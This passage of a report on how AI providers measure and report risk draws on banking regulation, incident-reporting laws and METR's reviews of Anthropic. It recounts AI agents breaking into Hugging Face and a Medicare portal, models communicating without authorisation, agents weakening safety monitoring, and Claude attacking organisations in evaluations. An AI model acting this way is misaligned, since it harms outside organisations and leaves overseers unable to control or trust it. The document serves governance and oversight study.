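Risk has fallen by 44%, stayed the same or more than doubled, depending on the weight, which sets how many rude replies count as much as one poisoning. A board that sees only the total leaves the choice of weight to an analyst.

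Banks have a better case for adding risks together, because they can express many of their losses in money. Even so, the Basel Committee doesn't require them to use a common metric for every risk, and expects it to be clear how each system combines exposures. It also expects reports to include more interpretation at higher levels of the organisation, because the figures there are more aggregated. An AI provider could likewise give its board separate rates for its five or six worst problems, each with a sentence of explanation.

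### Setting a threshold in advance

The limit of 50 serious doses a month makes that count a risk indicator, which is a metric that triggers a decision when it crosses a threshold set in advance. A committee can choose the threshold by working backwards from the harm. Suppose, as in the previous section's example, that users believe 40% of the doses the chatbot states and act on 10% of those they believe. Then about two people a month would take a serious dose if the chatbot stated 50, and about four would if it stated 100, as in the March report.

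A limit that the provider can meet, and then lowers each year, is probably more useful than a limit of zero, though the committee might find two people a month shocking and prefer zero. The chatbot would exceed a limit of zero every month, so staff would soon stop treating a breach as unusual. The shares of users who believe and act on a dose are guesses, so the committee should revisit the limit when it has better evidence.

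The Basel Committee wants banks to have early warnings before they breach a limit, and reports that recommend action where appropriate. An AI provider could put both in one table:

| Indicator | Early warning | Limit | Who acts at the limit | Committee hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious doses a month | 30 | 50 | Head of safety restricts answers about doses | Within two days |
| Share of conversations monitored | Below 80% | Below 70% | Head of engineering restores monitoring or pauses new features | Within a week |
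| Grader's recall on known cases | Below 85% | Below 75% | Head of analytics replaces the grader | In the next monthly report |
| Agent enters an outside computer system without permission | None | One case | Head of security stops all similar runs | The same day |

The second and third rows cover the monitoring itself. Without them, the board could mistake a failing grader for an improvement in the first row. Each row should name one person, because two people who share a duty may each wait for the other to act.

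The rule also has to account for uncertainty. The March estimate of 100 serious doses has a range of 40 to 190, so the true number could be below the limit of 50. If the rule required the whole range to be above 50, the provider would not have to act. It could also avoid acting by checking fewer flags, which widens the range. If the pharmacist had read only 250 flags and found two serious cases, the estimate would still be about 100, but the range would be about 12 to 350. For serious harms, it is safer to act when the best estimate crosses the limit, while for minor ones a provider can wait for stronger evidence.

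Setting the threshold in advance helps only if people keep to it when a result is inconvenient. Anthropic reworded some of the risk thresholds in its August 2026 risk report. thezvi found the new wording for automated research acceptable, but worried that the wording for new biological weapons covered too few routes to the harm. He now expects any leading AI company that crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it.

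Some threshold changes are justified, since a first threshold is often a guess. The committee, not the product team, should approve them, and the next report should show the result under both the old and the new threshold.

### What the board should hear at once

The Basel Committee says that how often banks report a risk should depend on how fast it can change. Banks may need some figures within the day, and the committee lists unauthorised access to computer systems among the time-critical indicators. A slow rise in emotional reliance can wait for a quarterly report, but boards need to hear sooner if a company has been hacked.

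A warning can arrive late because nobody escalates it. According to a letter from Representative Casar (2026) to Anthropic, OpenAI acknowledged that an internal team had seen its models communicating without authorisation in late May 2026, but nobody escalated the matter. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A written rule that staff report any such sighting to the head of security the same day might have helped, because the team would not have had to judge how important it was.

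An escalation rule can't help until somebody looks at the records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case where the delay came before anyone noticed a problem. Staff began reviewing old test records on Thursday 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests that day. They identified three incidents on Friday, and on Monday they notified the affected organisations, except one they had not yet managed to reach. The response was quick once the review began, but the earliest incident dated from April.

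Providers can practise for such requests. The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) notes that some banks still struggle to produce accurate one-off reports in a crisis, and suggests practising in good times. A risk committee could ask during a quiet week how many agents had internet access last month, and see whether it gets a reliable answer within three days.

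### What AI providers can learn from banks

When the financial crisis began, many banks couldn't add up quickly how much they stood to lose from a single borrower or industry, because each division kept its own records. BCBS 239 was a response to this. Several of its ideas apply to AI almost unchanged:

- A bank should keep a "dictionary" of its terms. At an AI provider, this would stop one team from counting affected users while another counts messages.
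- Managers should understand what the figures leave out, and the board should know about gaps in the reports it receives.
- The board decides what information it needs, and tells managers when a report falls short.
- Reports should look ahead as well as back. A provider could include a forecast for its next model.

A bank should also reconcile its risk data with other sources, including its accounts where appropriate. An AI provider could similarly compare its billing records with its monitoring data. If it charged customers for 12 million requests and its monitoring system recorded 10 million, someone should be able to explain the other 2 million. This check doesn't require access to the text of the requests, and it would reveal some unknown gaps in monitoring coverage.

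Other parts of the banking model don't transfer as well. A bank can check its predictions because it eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but an AI provider seldom learns whether a user took the wrong dose of a medicine. A bank also keeps a record of every loan, whereas an AI provider may have promised to delete the conversations its analysts would like to count.

Banks have also struggled to follow the principles, which have applied to the largest of them since 2016. The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) reports that supervisors judged only two of 31 banks fully compliant. No principle was fully in place at every bank. Average ratings for timeliness and for the accuracy of reports had fallen since 2019, though some of the fall may reflect stricter inspections. The committee blamed old and fragmented computer systems,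 small budgets and boards that paid too little attention.

These ratings measure how far banks follow the principles, not whether following them prevents losses. The principles are sensible lessons from a crisis, but nobody has tested them in a trial. AI companies have newer computer systems than most banks, which should make the technical part easier but won't make their boards more attentive.

### The US guidance on model risk

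US regulators also have guidance on models, by which they mean complex statistical methods that turn data into estimates, such as credit scores. Articles about AI governance often cite the 2011 version, SR 11-7, but the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026).

The new version of the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* sets no enforceable standards, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing rapidly. A bank's small classifier for spotting bad chatbot replies could therefore fall under the guidance, while a large language model doing the same job would not. Regulators still expect banks to choose suitable controls for tools the guidance leaves out. *Model Risk Management*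 (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, one of the other two regulators, promises a request for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

US model-risk guidance was written for another purpose, so AI companies that follow it do so voluntarily, but it can still be useful to them. For example, the Federal Reserve warns that several models may fail together if they rely on the same data or methods. If one language model grades every problem on a provider's dashboard, a single fault in that model could make all the measured rates fall at once, and the board might mistake this for a broad improvement.

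### How readers interpret "unlikely"

Many risk reports end with a phrase such as "low risk" or "unlikely", which people interpret very differently. In 1951, US intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had helped write the warning, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording.

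The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "unlikely" as one below 33%. In an experiment published in 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked 223 people what probabilities they thought such terms were meant to convey in sentences from the IPCC. The answers varied widely and differed with people's views on climate change. They were typically closer to 50% than the IPCC's definitions.

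When the researchers printed the range beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", readers' answers were more consistent and closer to the official meaning. This worked better than letting people look up the terms in a table. In 2014, a later study found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages. A provider should therefore put the number in the sentence, since a definition in an appendix will help fewer readers.

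Most of the people in these experiments were not experts, but Kent's colleagues were, and they also disagreed about what the words meant. A board that includes statisticians may have the same problem. Words may be even less reliable for the rare disasters that AI companies worry about, because "very low" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million. The experiments didn't test probabilities that small.

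### Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's ratings of its own models leave the reader much to guess. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated the risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". The company used almost the same words in February 2026. In August, it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

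A board member would want to know whether Anthropic now thinks a catastrophe is more probable or is just less sure. According to thezvi, Anthropic's step-by-step argument still led to a rating of "very low" for the main risks it analysed, but the company chose "low" because of increased uncertainty.

More uncertainty can be a good reason to raise a rating even if the best guess stays the same. Suppose a company's best guess is that a disaster has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening this year. If it then admits a 10% chance that its reasoning is wrong and the true probability is 1 in 1,000, the overall probability is:

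0.9 × 1/100,000 + 0.1 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1.1 in 10,000

This figure is about eleven times the best guess, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The same change in rating could also reflect a small increase in an estimate that was already near the boundary between two labels, and a reader can't tell from the labels which happened.

The February and August ratings also differ in scope. In February, Anthropic's description of the threat included harm from "more innocent mistakes" as well as from models with dangerous goals. According to thezvi, the August version leaves out honest mistakes. It also covers more capable models. Because the higher rating applies to a narrower kind of harm, concern may have increased more than the one-step change suggests.

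The February summary is also inconsistent. Its table rates three of the four risks "very low", adding "but not negligible" for two of them, but the sentence below the table calls all four "low". Someone who remembered only that sentence would think nothing had changed by August.

A clearer rating would state the event, the period and a range of probabilities. For example, a company could write: "We think the chance that our models' misalignment contributes to a catastrophe in the next six months is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 500. In February our upper figure was 1 in 2,000. We raised it because we had missed several serious incidents." These numbers are invented, and an honest range might be wider.

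The company should label these figures as judgements, because they can look more scientific than they are and no company has data on AI catastrophes from which to calculate them. A vague word would be based on the same guess, but with a range, a board member who thinks 1 in 500 is far too high a risk can say so, and next year's board can see whether the company's estimate has changed.

### The questions in Casar's letters

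In response to Anthropic's July announcement of its cybersecurity incidents, Casar and 21 other members of the US Congress sent the company 17 questions on 10 August. Casar wrote again on 2 September because he considered the reply insufficient. Many of his questions would be good ones for any board that receives a risk figure to ask.

One point to report was which period, models and kinds of test the 141,006 reviewed runs covered. They were evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, not customer traffic. The models were working on hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, so the results can't show how often Claude attacks anyone in ordinary use.

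The choice of unit also affects the reported rate. Anthropic counted three incidents, but they involved six runs, four of which attacked the same organisation. That makes one incident per 47,000 runs, or one harmful run per 23,500. After the company found a fourth incident and widened its search, the total was seven harmful runs among 481 million transcripts, or about 1 in 69 million. This last figure is favourable to the company but close to meaningless as a risk estimate, because about 98% of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access.

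Casar had asked whether the first three incidents were the only ones, and the fourth also showed that they were not. The first announcement would have been better if it had described how the search worked and what it could have missed. It is also safer to write "we have found three so far" than "there were three".

Board members don't need technical training to ask what evidence supports a conclusion. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude's written reasoning suggested that it believed the targets were part of a simulation. Casar and colleagues also asked what other evidence supported this claim, since Anthropic's own research had shown that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that Claude had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.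 It wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

The letters also included questions about when staff must escalate an incident to the company's leaders and what Anthropic still didn't know about each incident. Every risk report should answer the second question, because people rarely volunteer that information.

Casar's request for guardrails that "guarantee" no recurrence is less useful. No company can honestly promise that, and a board that insists on it will get a refusal or a false assurance. The board would learn more by asking how quickly staff would detect another incident and what evidence they have for their answer.

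### Whom the analysts should report to

A product manager who wants to release a model on time has a reason to prefer "flags fell 30%" to a fuller account of the result. An analyst whose bonus depends on that manager may not insist on the fuller account. The analyst can present a favourable figure without lying, because there are usually several defensible choices of grader, denominator and comparison month, and one will make the result look better than the rest.

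Bank regulators have thought about this conflict for years. The Basel Committee wants independent people to validate a bank's risk data and reports, separately from the bank's audits. US regulators use the term "effective challenge" for critical review by experts who can get things changed. The Federal Reserve wrote in its 2011 guidance that such challenge depends on "incentives, competence, and influence".

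Independence alone doesn't give reviewers the competence to notice a problem or the influence to act on it. OpenAI's expert testers were competent enough to sense that something was wrong with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but they didn't have enough influence to stop the company from releasing it.

There is also a case for keeping analysts close to the product. An analyst in a distant risk department may spend a week investigating a jump that someone on the product team knows came from a change to the standing instructions. In the 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve says that the quality of a review depends on its rigour and effectiveness rather than on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. But it still lists conflicting incentives between a model's developers and its reviewers as something to manage.

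A provider can get most of both benefits by dividing the work. Analysts on the product team can run the graders and explain changes. A separate group, whose pay doesn't depend on releases, should choose which flags people read, approve the definitions and send the figures to the risk committee. The product team can add comments but shouldn't be able to edit the numbers. A small company without a second group could ask an analyst from another product to do that group's work, or hire someone from outside to handle the few figures that could stop a release.

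The separate group also needs a way to reach the committee between meetings. In the invented example, the head of safety could restrict answers about doses without asking permission, but only the committee could delay the release. If the analyst can reach the committee only through the manager in charge of that release, the committee may not get the warning until after the release.

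## Reports required by law and checks by outsiders

A regulator usually receives only what the law requires a provider to send, while a risk committee can ask the provider's analysts for more figures. The main AI laws require providers to report individual incidents and describe their safety procedures, but none requires them to tell regulators regularly how often their systems misbehave.

### What each regime requires

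| Regime | What the provider reports | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | National market surveillance authorities | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for the worst infrastructure failures |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
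| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual independent audits | | From 2028 |

Article 72 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring the kind of measurement described in earlier sections. The provider of a high-risk system, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. One of these is on accuracy, so most providers will have to calculate some rates. They don't have to send authorities their results regularly, but authorities can ask to see the technical documentation, which includes the monitoring plan.

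Under Article 73, an incident is serious if it leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report once it finds a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The Act also requires deployers to tell providers about serious incidents, so a hospital that discovers an injury would have to inform the firm that sold it the software.

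Most of these duties were to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that a July amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

General-purpose models have separate rules, which have applied since August 2025. Providers of the most capable ones must report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets specific deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. It then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident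 is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

Signatories also have to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, but they can choose the format, such as a range of percentages or a single word like "moderate". A regulator may therefore receive a label that readers interpret in different ways.

California's definition of an incident is much narrower than the EU's. It covers four kinds of event:

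- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

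The last one could apply to agents like those that weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring, but only if they used deception and the catastrophic risk was materially higher. The provider is the first to judge whether the risk was materially higher, and if it decides the risk wasn't, it doesn't have to report. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

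New York modelled the final version of its law on California's but shortened the deadline. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers.

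The EU's Digital Services Act, which isn't specific to AI, requires online services that moderate content to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. This is useful, though a service could choose the most flattering figure, such as a low false positive rate when its precision is poor.

### Why incident counts can mislead a regulator

Suppose provider A handles a billion conversations a month, has ten serious incidents and detects 80% of them, so it files eight reports. Provider B handles 50 million conversations, has five incidents and detects 20%, so it files one. A regulator who saw only the reports would probably investigate A, although incidents per conversation are ten times as common at B.

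Counting only reported incidents also gives providers a reason not to look for more. If B improved its monitoring until it detected every incident, it would file five times as many reports and attract more attention from regulators and newspapers. Regulators could reduce this problem by also requiring providers to report the total amount of use, the share monitored and the estimated recall of the monitoring each year. Providers that measure their recall already have these figures.

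Incident reports are still the right tool for rare disasters, because nobody can calculate a useful rate from a single event, and a regulator needs to know about it within days.

### What the OECD asks about metrics

The OECD runs a voluntary reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process, the G7 countries' 2023 agreement on advanced AI. Companies fill in a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers. One question is whether the company uses quantitative or qualitative metrics to evaluate risk, and with what caveats, but a company can answer it fully without reporting any measurements.

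Anthropic and OpenAI both took part in the first round in 2025. Their approaches rest on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which set thresholds mainly for what a model can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. These thresholds are a reasonable basis for deciding on safeguards before a release, but they don't measure how often a released model causes trouble. Nobody independently checks the companies' answers either, so the questionnaire is more useful for comparing their procedures than their risks.

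### The late report of the Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government didn't hear about it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

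For at least two months, the government didn't know about the breach, so it had no reason to look for the weakness the agent had used, check which records the agent had reached or consider warning the people concerned. Evidence can also disappear in that time. A portal that deleted its access logs after 60 days would have lost its record of a June breach by September. The effects turned out to be minor, but the delay would have been the same if they had been severe.

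California's law would probably not have required a report, because nobody seems to have been injured. Under the stricter EU code, OpenAI would have had five days to tell the AI Office if the agent had breached a European health portal in the same way and the breach counted as serious.

But these deadlines generally start when a provider becomes aware of an incident, not when it happens. Anthropic's July announcement of its cybersecurity incidents would have met a 15-day deadline, even though the earliest had gone unnoticed for months. Like an internal escalation rule, a strict deadline does little good unless the provider also has to monitor its systems. A 72-hour rule would have led OpenAI to disclose the Medicare breach months earlier if its staff knew about it in June, but almost no earlier if they found it in an old log in September.

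### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Laws mostly leave regulators to rely on the provider's own account. METR has checked several of Anthropic's accounts against nonpublic material.

Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report does not adequately support this claim. Part of the evidence was a survey on how people at the company used the model. METR found that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

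The small sample matters more than the miscount. If none of 16 employees answers yes to a question, the share of all employees who would say yes could still plausibly be as high as 17%, or 18% if only 15 really answered. A more serious problem, which a larger survey wouldn't solve, is that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work, as METR had found in earlier research. METR also objected that AI could greatly accelerate research, and add to the danger, before completely automating that research.

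METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. The tests are better evidence, because a company that had automated a field might not announce it. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report. A regulator who received only the report would therefore have lacked good evidence for its conclusion, even though the conclusion was correct.

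In October, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's August report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic bases its argument that the risk is low on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that unknown severe misalignment is unlikely, and that the company could probably prevent some of the resulting harm. The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

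That agreement could be short-lived. If a model is safe because it can't do much damage, a more capable successor may not be, and the reviewers weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the private version of the report also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version were therefore likely to trust the monitoring too much, even if every sentence in it was true.

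Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR says it kept all its conclusions and made only minor changes after the company's comments. This is to Anthropic's credit, but readers can't rely on such restraint, since a company with a veto could use it to block the most important review.

### A private estimate just below two

METR's next assessment shows more precisely how private evidence can change a conclusion. The August report said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true factor could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording would be equally correct for a factor of 1.2.

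The difference mattered because Anthropic uses an early-warning threshold for automated research. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly already crossed that threshold.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators spent about eleven weeks examining internal training metrics, test scores of unreleased models and interviews with researchers. Most of them concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

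Brinsa explains part of this uncertainty. A composite of many test scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The interval around that estimate, 1.5 to 2.8, covered only the error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An overseer who saw only the first interval would have considered a factor of 1.1 practically impossible.

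Anthropic's employees also estimated in informal polls how much the best internal model sped up their own work, and their average answer was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which seems right, because an employee who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait a week for a training run.

### The assessors now working inside the companies

Most of these reviews relied on documents and interviews that the company agreed to provide. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR staff much wider access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, adds that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions but can require narrow redactions.

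Wide access helps because outsiders may not know what to request. Anthropic found its fourth cybersecurity incident only because it was collecting transcripts for METR. Even with perfect checking, an evaluator who had received only the transcripts from the company's first search would have confirmed only three incidents.

OpenAI's programme is more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce), each with an agreed scope. Transluce details its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff can examine a handful of models, including their raw written reasoning, along with selected internal tests and many old transcripts. They want to find out how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

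Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to agree. OpenAI may also redact non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That last restriction could keep the most important findings from the public, since a company's strongest model may be used internally for months before the public hears of it.

Two other terms partly make up for this. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI declined, so readers will know what it couldn't examine. It will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee, unlike the public, can compare what OpenAI's managers tell it with an outside account.

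In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an OpenAI employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This requirement may deter employees from reporting that a test was rigged.

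OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary invitation, but concludes that the pilot does not keep Altman's promise. Both judgements are fair. Assessors can still find a bad test in six weeks with old transcripts, and Transluce expects a more complete assessment in early 2027.

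### Whether the assessors are independent

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison and argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, which can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

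The argument about authority is the most convincing. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change, and the bank can't dismiss the examiner. METR can only publish its findings, and it needs Anthropic's permission to return. Social ties could make a reviewer more lenient, but METR's published reviews have called one section inadequately supported and another report far from adequate.

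A more ordinary conflict of interest arises when a company pays its own evaluator. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, but Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

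Companies also pay their financial auditors, so payment alone doesn't make an evaluation worthless. But the law requires financial audits, and professional standards limit what an auditor can overlook. AI evaluators have neither protection yet. The Illinois law will require audits of large developers from 2028, so those developers will no longer be able to avoid an audit by ending a contract.

### Confidentiality and disclosure

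Anthropic redacted most of the evidence about the speed of its own research that METR found most informative. METR could say where the redactions affected its conclusions, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the central question.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason deserves to be taken seriously, because if rapid progress is itself dangerous, publishing information that speeds it up would increase the danger. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information could help malicious actors. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed.

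In late November, the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked about the basis for the redactions. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not give the committee either the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and described this as a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

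Cotra (2026), who works on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods yet for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so there is little an auditor can simply verify. Cotra therefore recommends that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible and let readers form their own views. Other companies could then copy what works, scientists who don't profit from faster development could help set standards, and readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

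The last argument is especially strong now that companies choose their own evaluators. If the public sees only a verdict of "low risk", it can't tell a careless evaluator from a careful one, and a company has an incentive to hire the careless one. Cotra concedes that some redactions are unavoidable and that METR's report on the Hugging Face incident left out its prompts and code.

How much information redaction keeps from outsiders depends on the subject. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which was about agents going rogue inside the companies. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The later assessment was about how quickly Anthropic improves its models, which is much closer to a trade secret.

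Most figures in a monitoring report would not help a competitor build a better model. Examples are the share of certain tool calls that Anthropic's monitor checks (25%) and the number of flags a reviewer confirmed (83 of 1,000). A detailed list of unmonitored systems might help someone planning misuse, but a provider could keep that list private and still publish its overall coverage. Providers should therefore disclose monitoring data by default and state a reason for each exception.

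California's law lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, but the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years, which leaves a record for later investigators but doesn't help anyone deciding about a model today.

Evidence that is too dangerous to publish can still be shown to more than one evaluator. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it received an unredacted copy and could compare it with the public one (METR, 2026). A parliamentary committee that can't see the redacted evidence could ask Anthropic to show it to a second evaluator, chosen by the government and bound by the same confidentiality. If both evaluators independently reached the same conclusion, the public would have a better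 reason to believe it, and competitors would learn nothing new.
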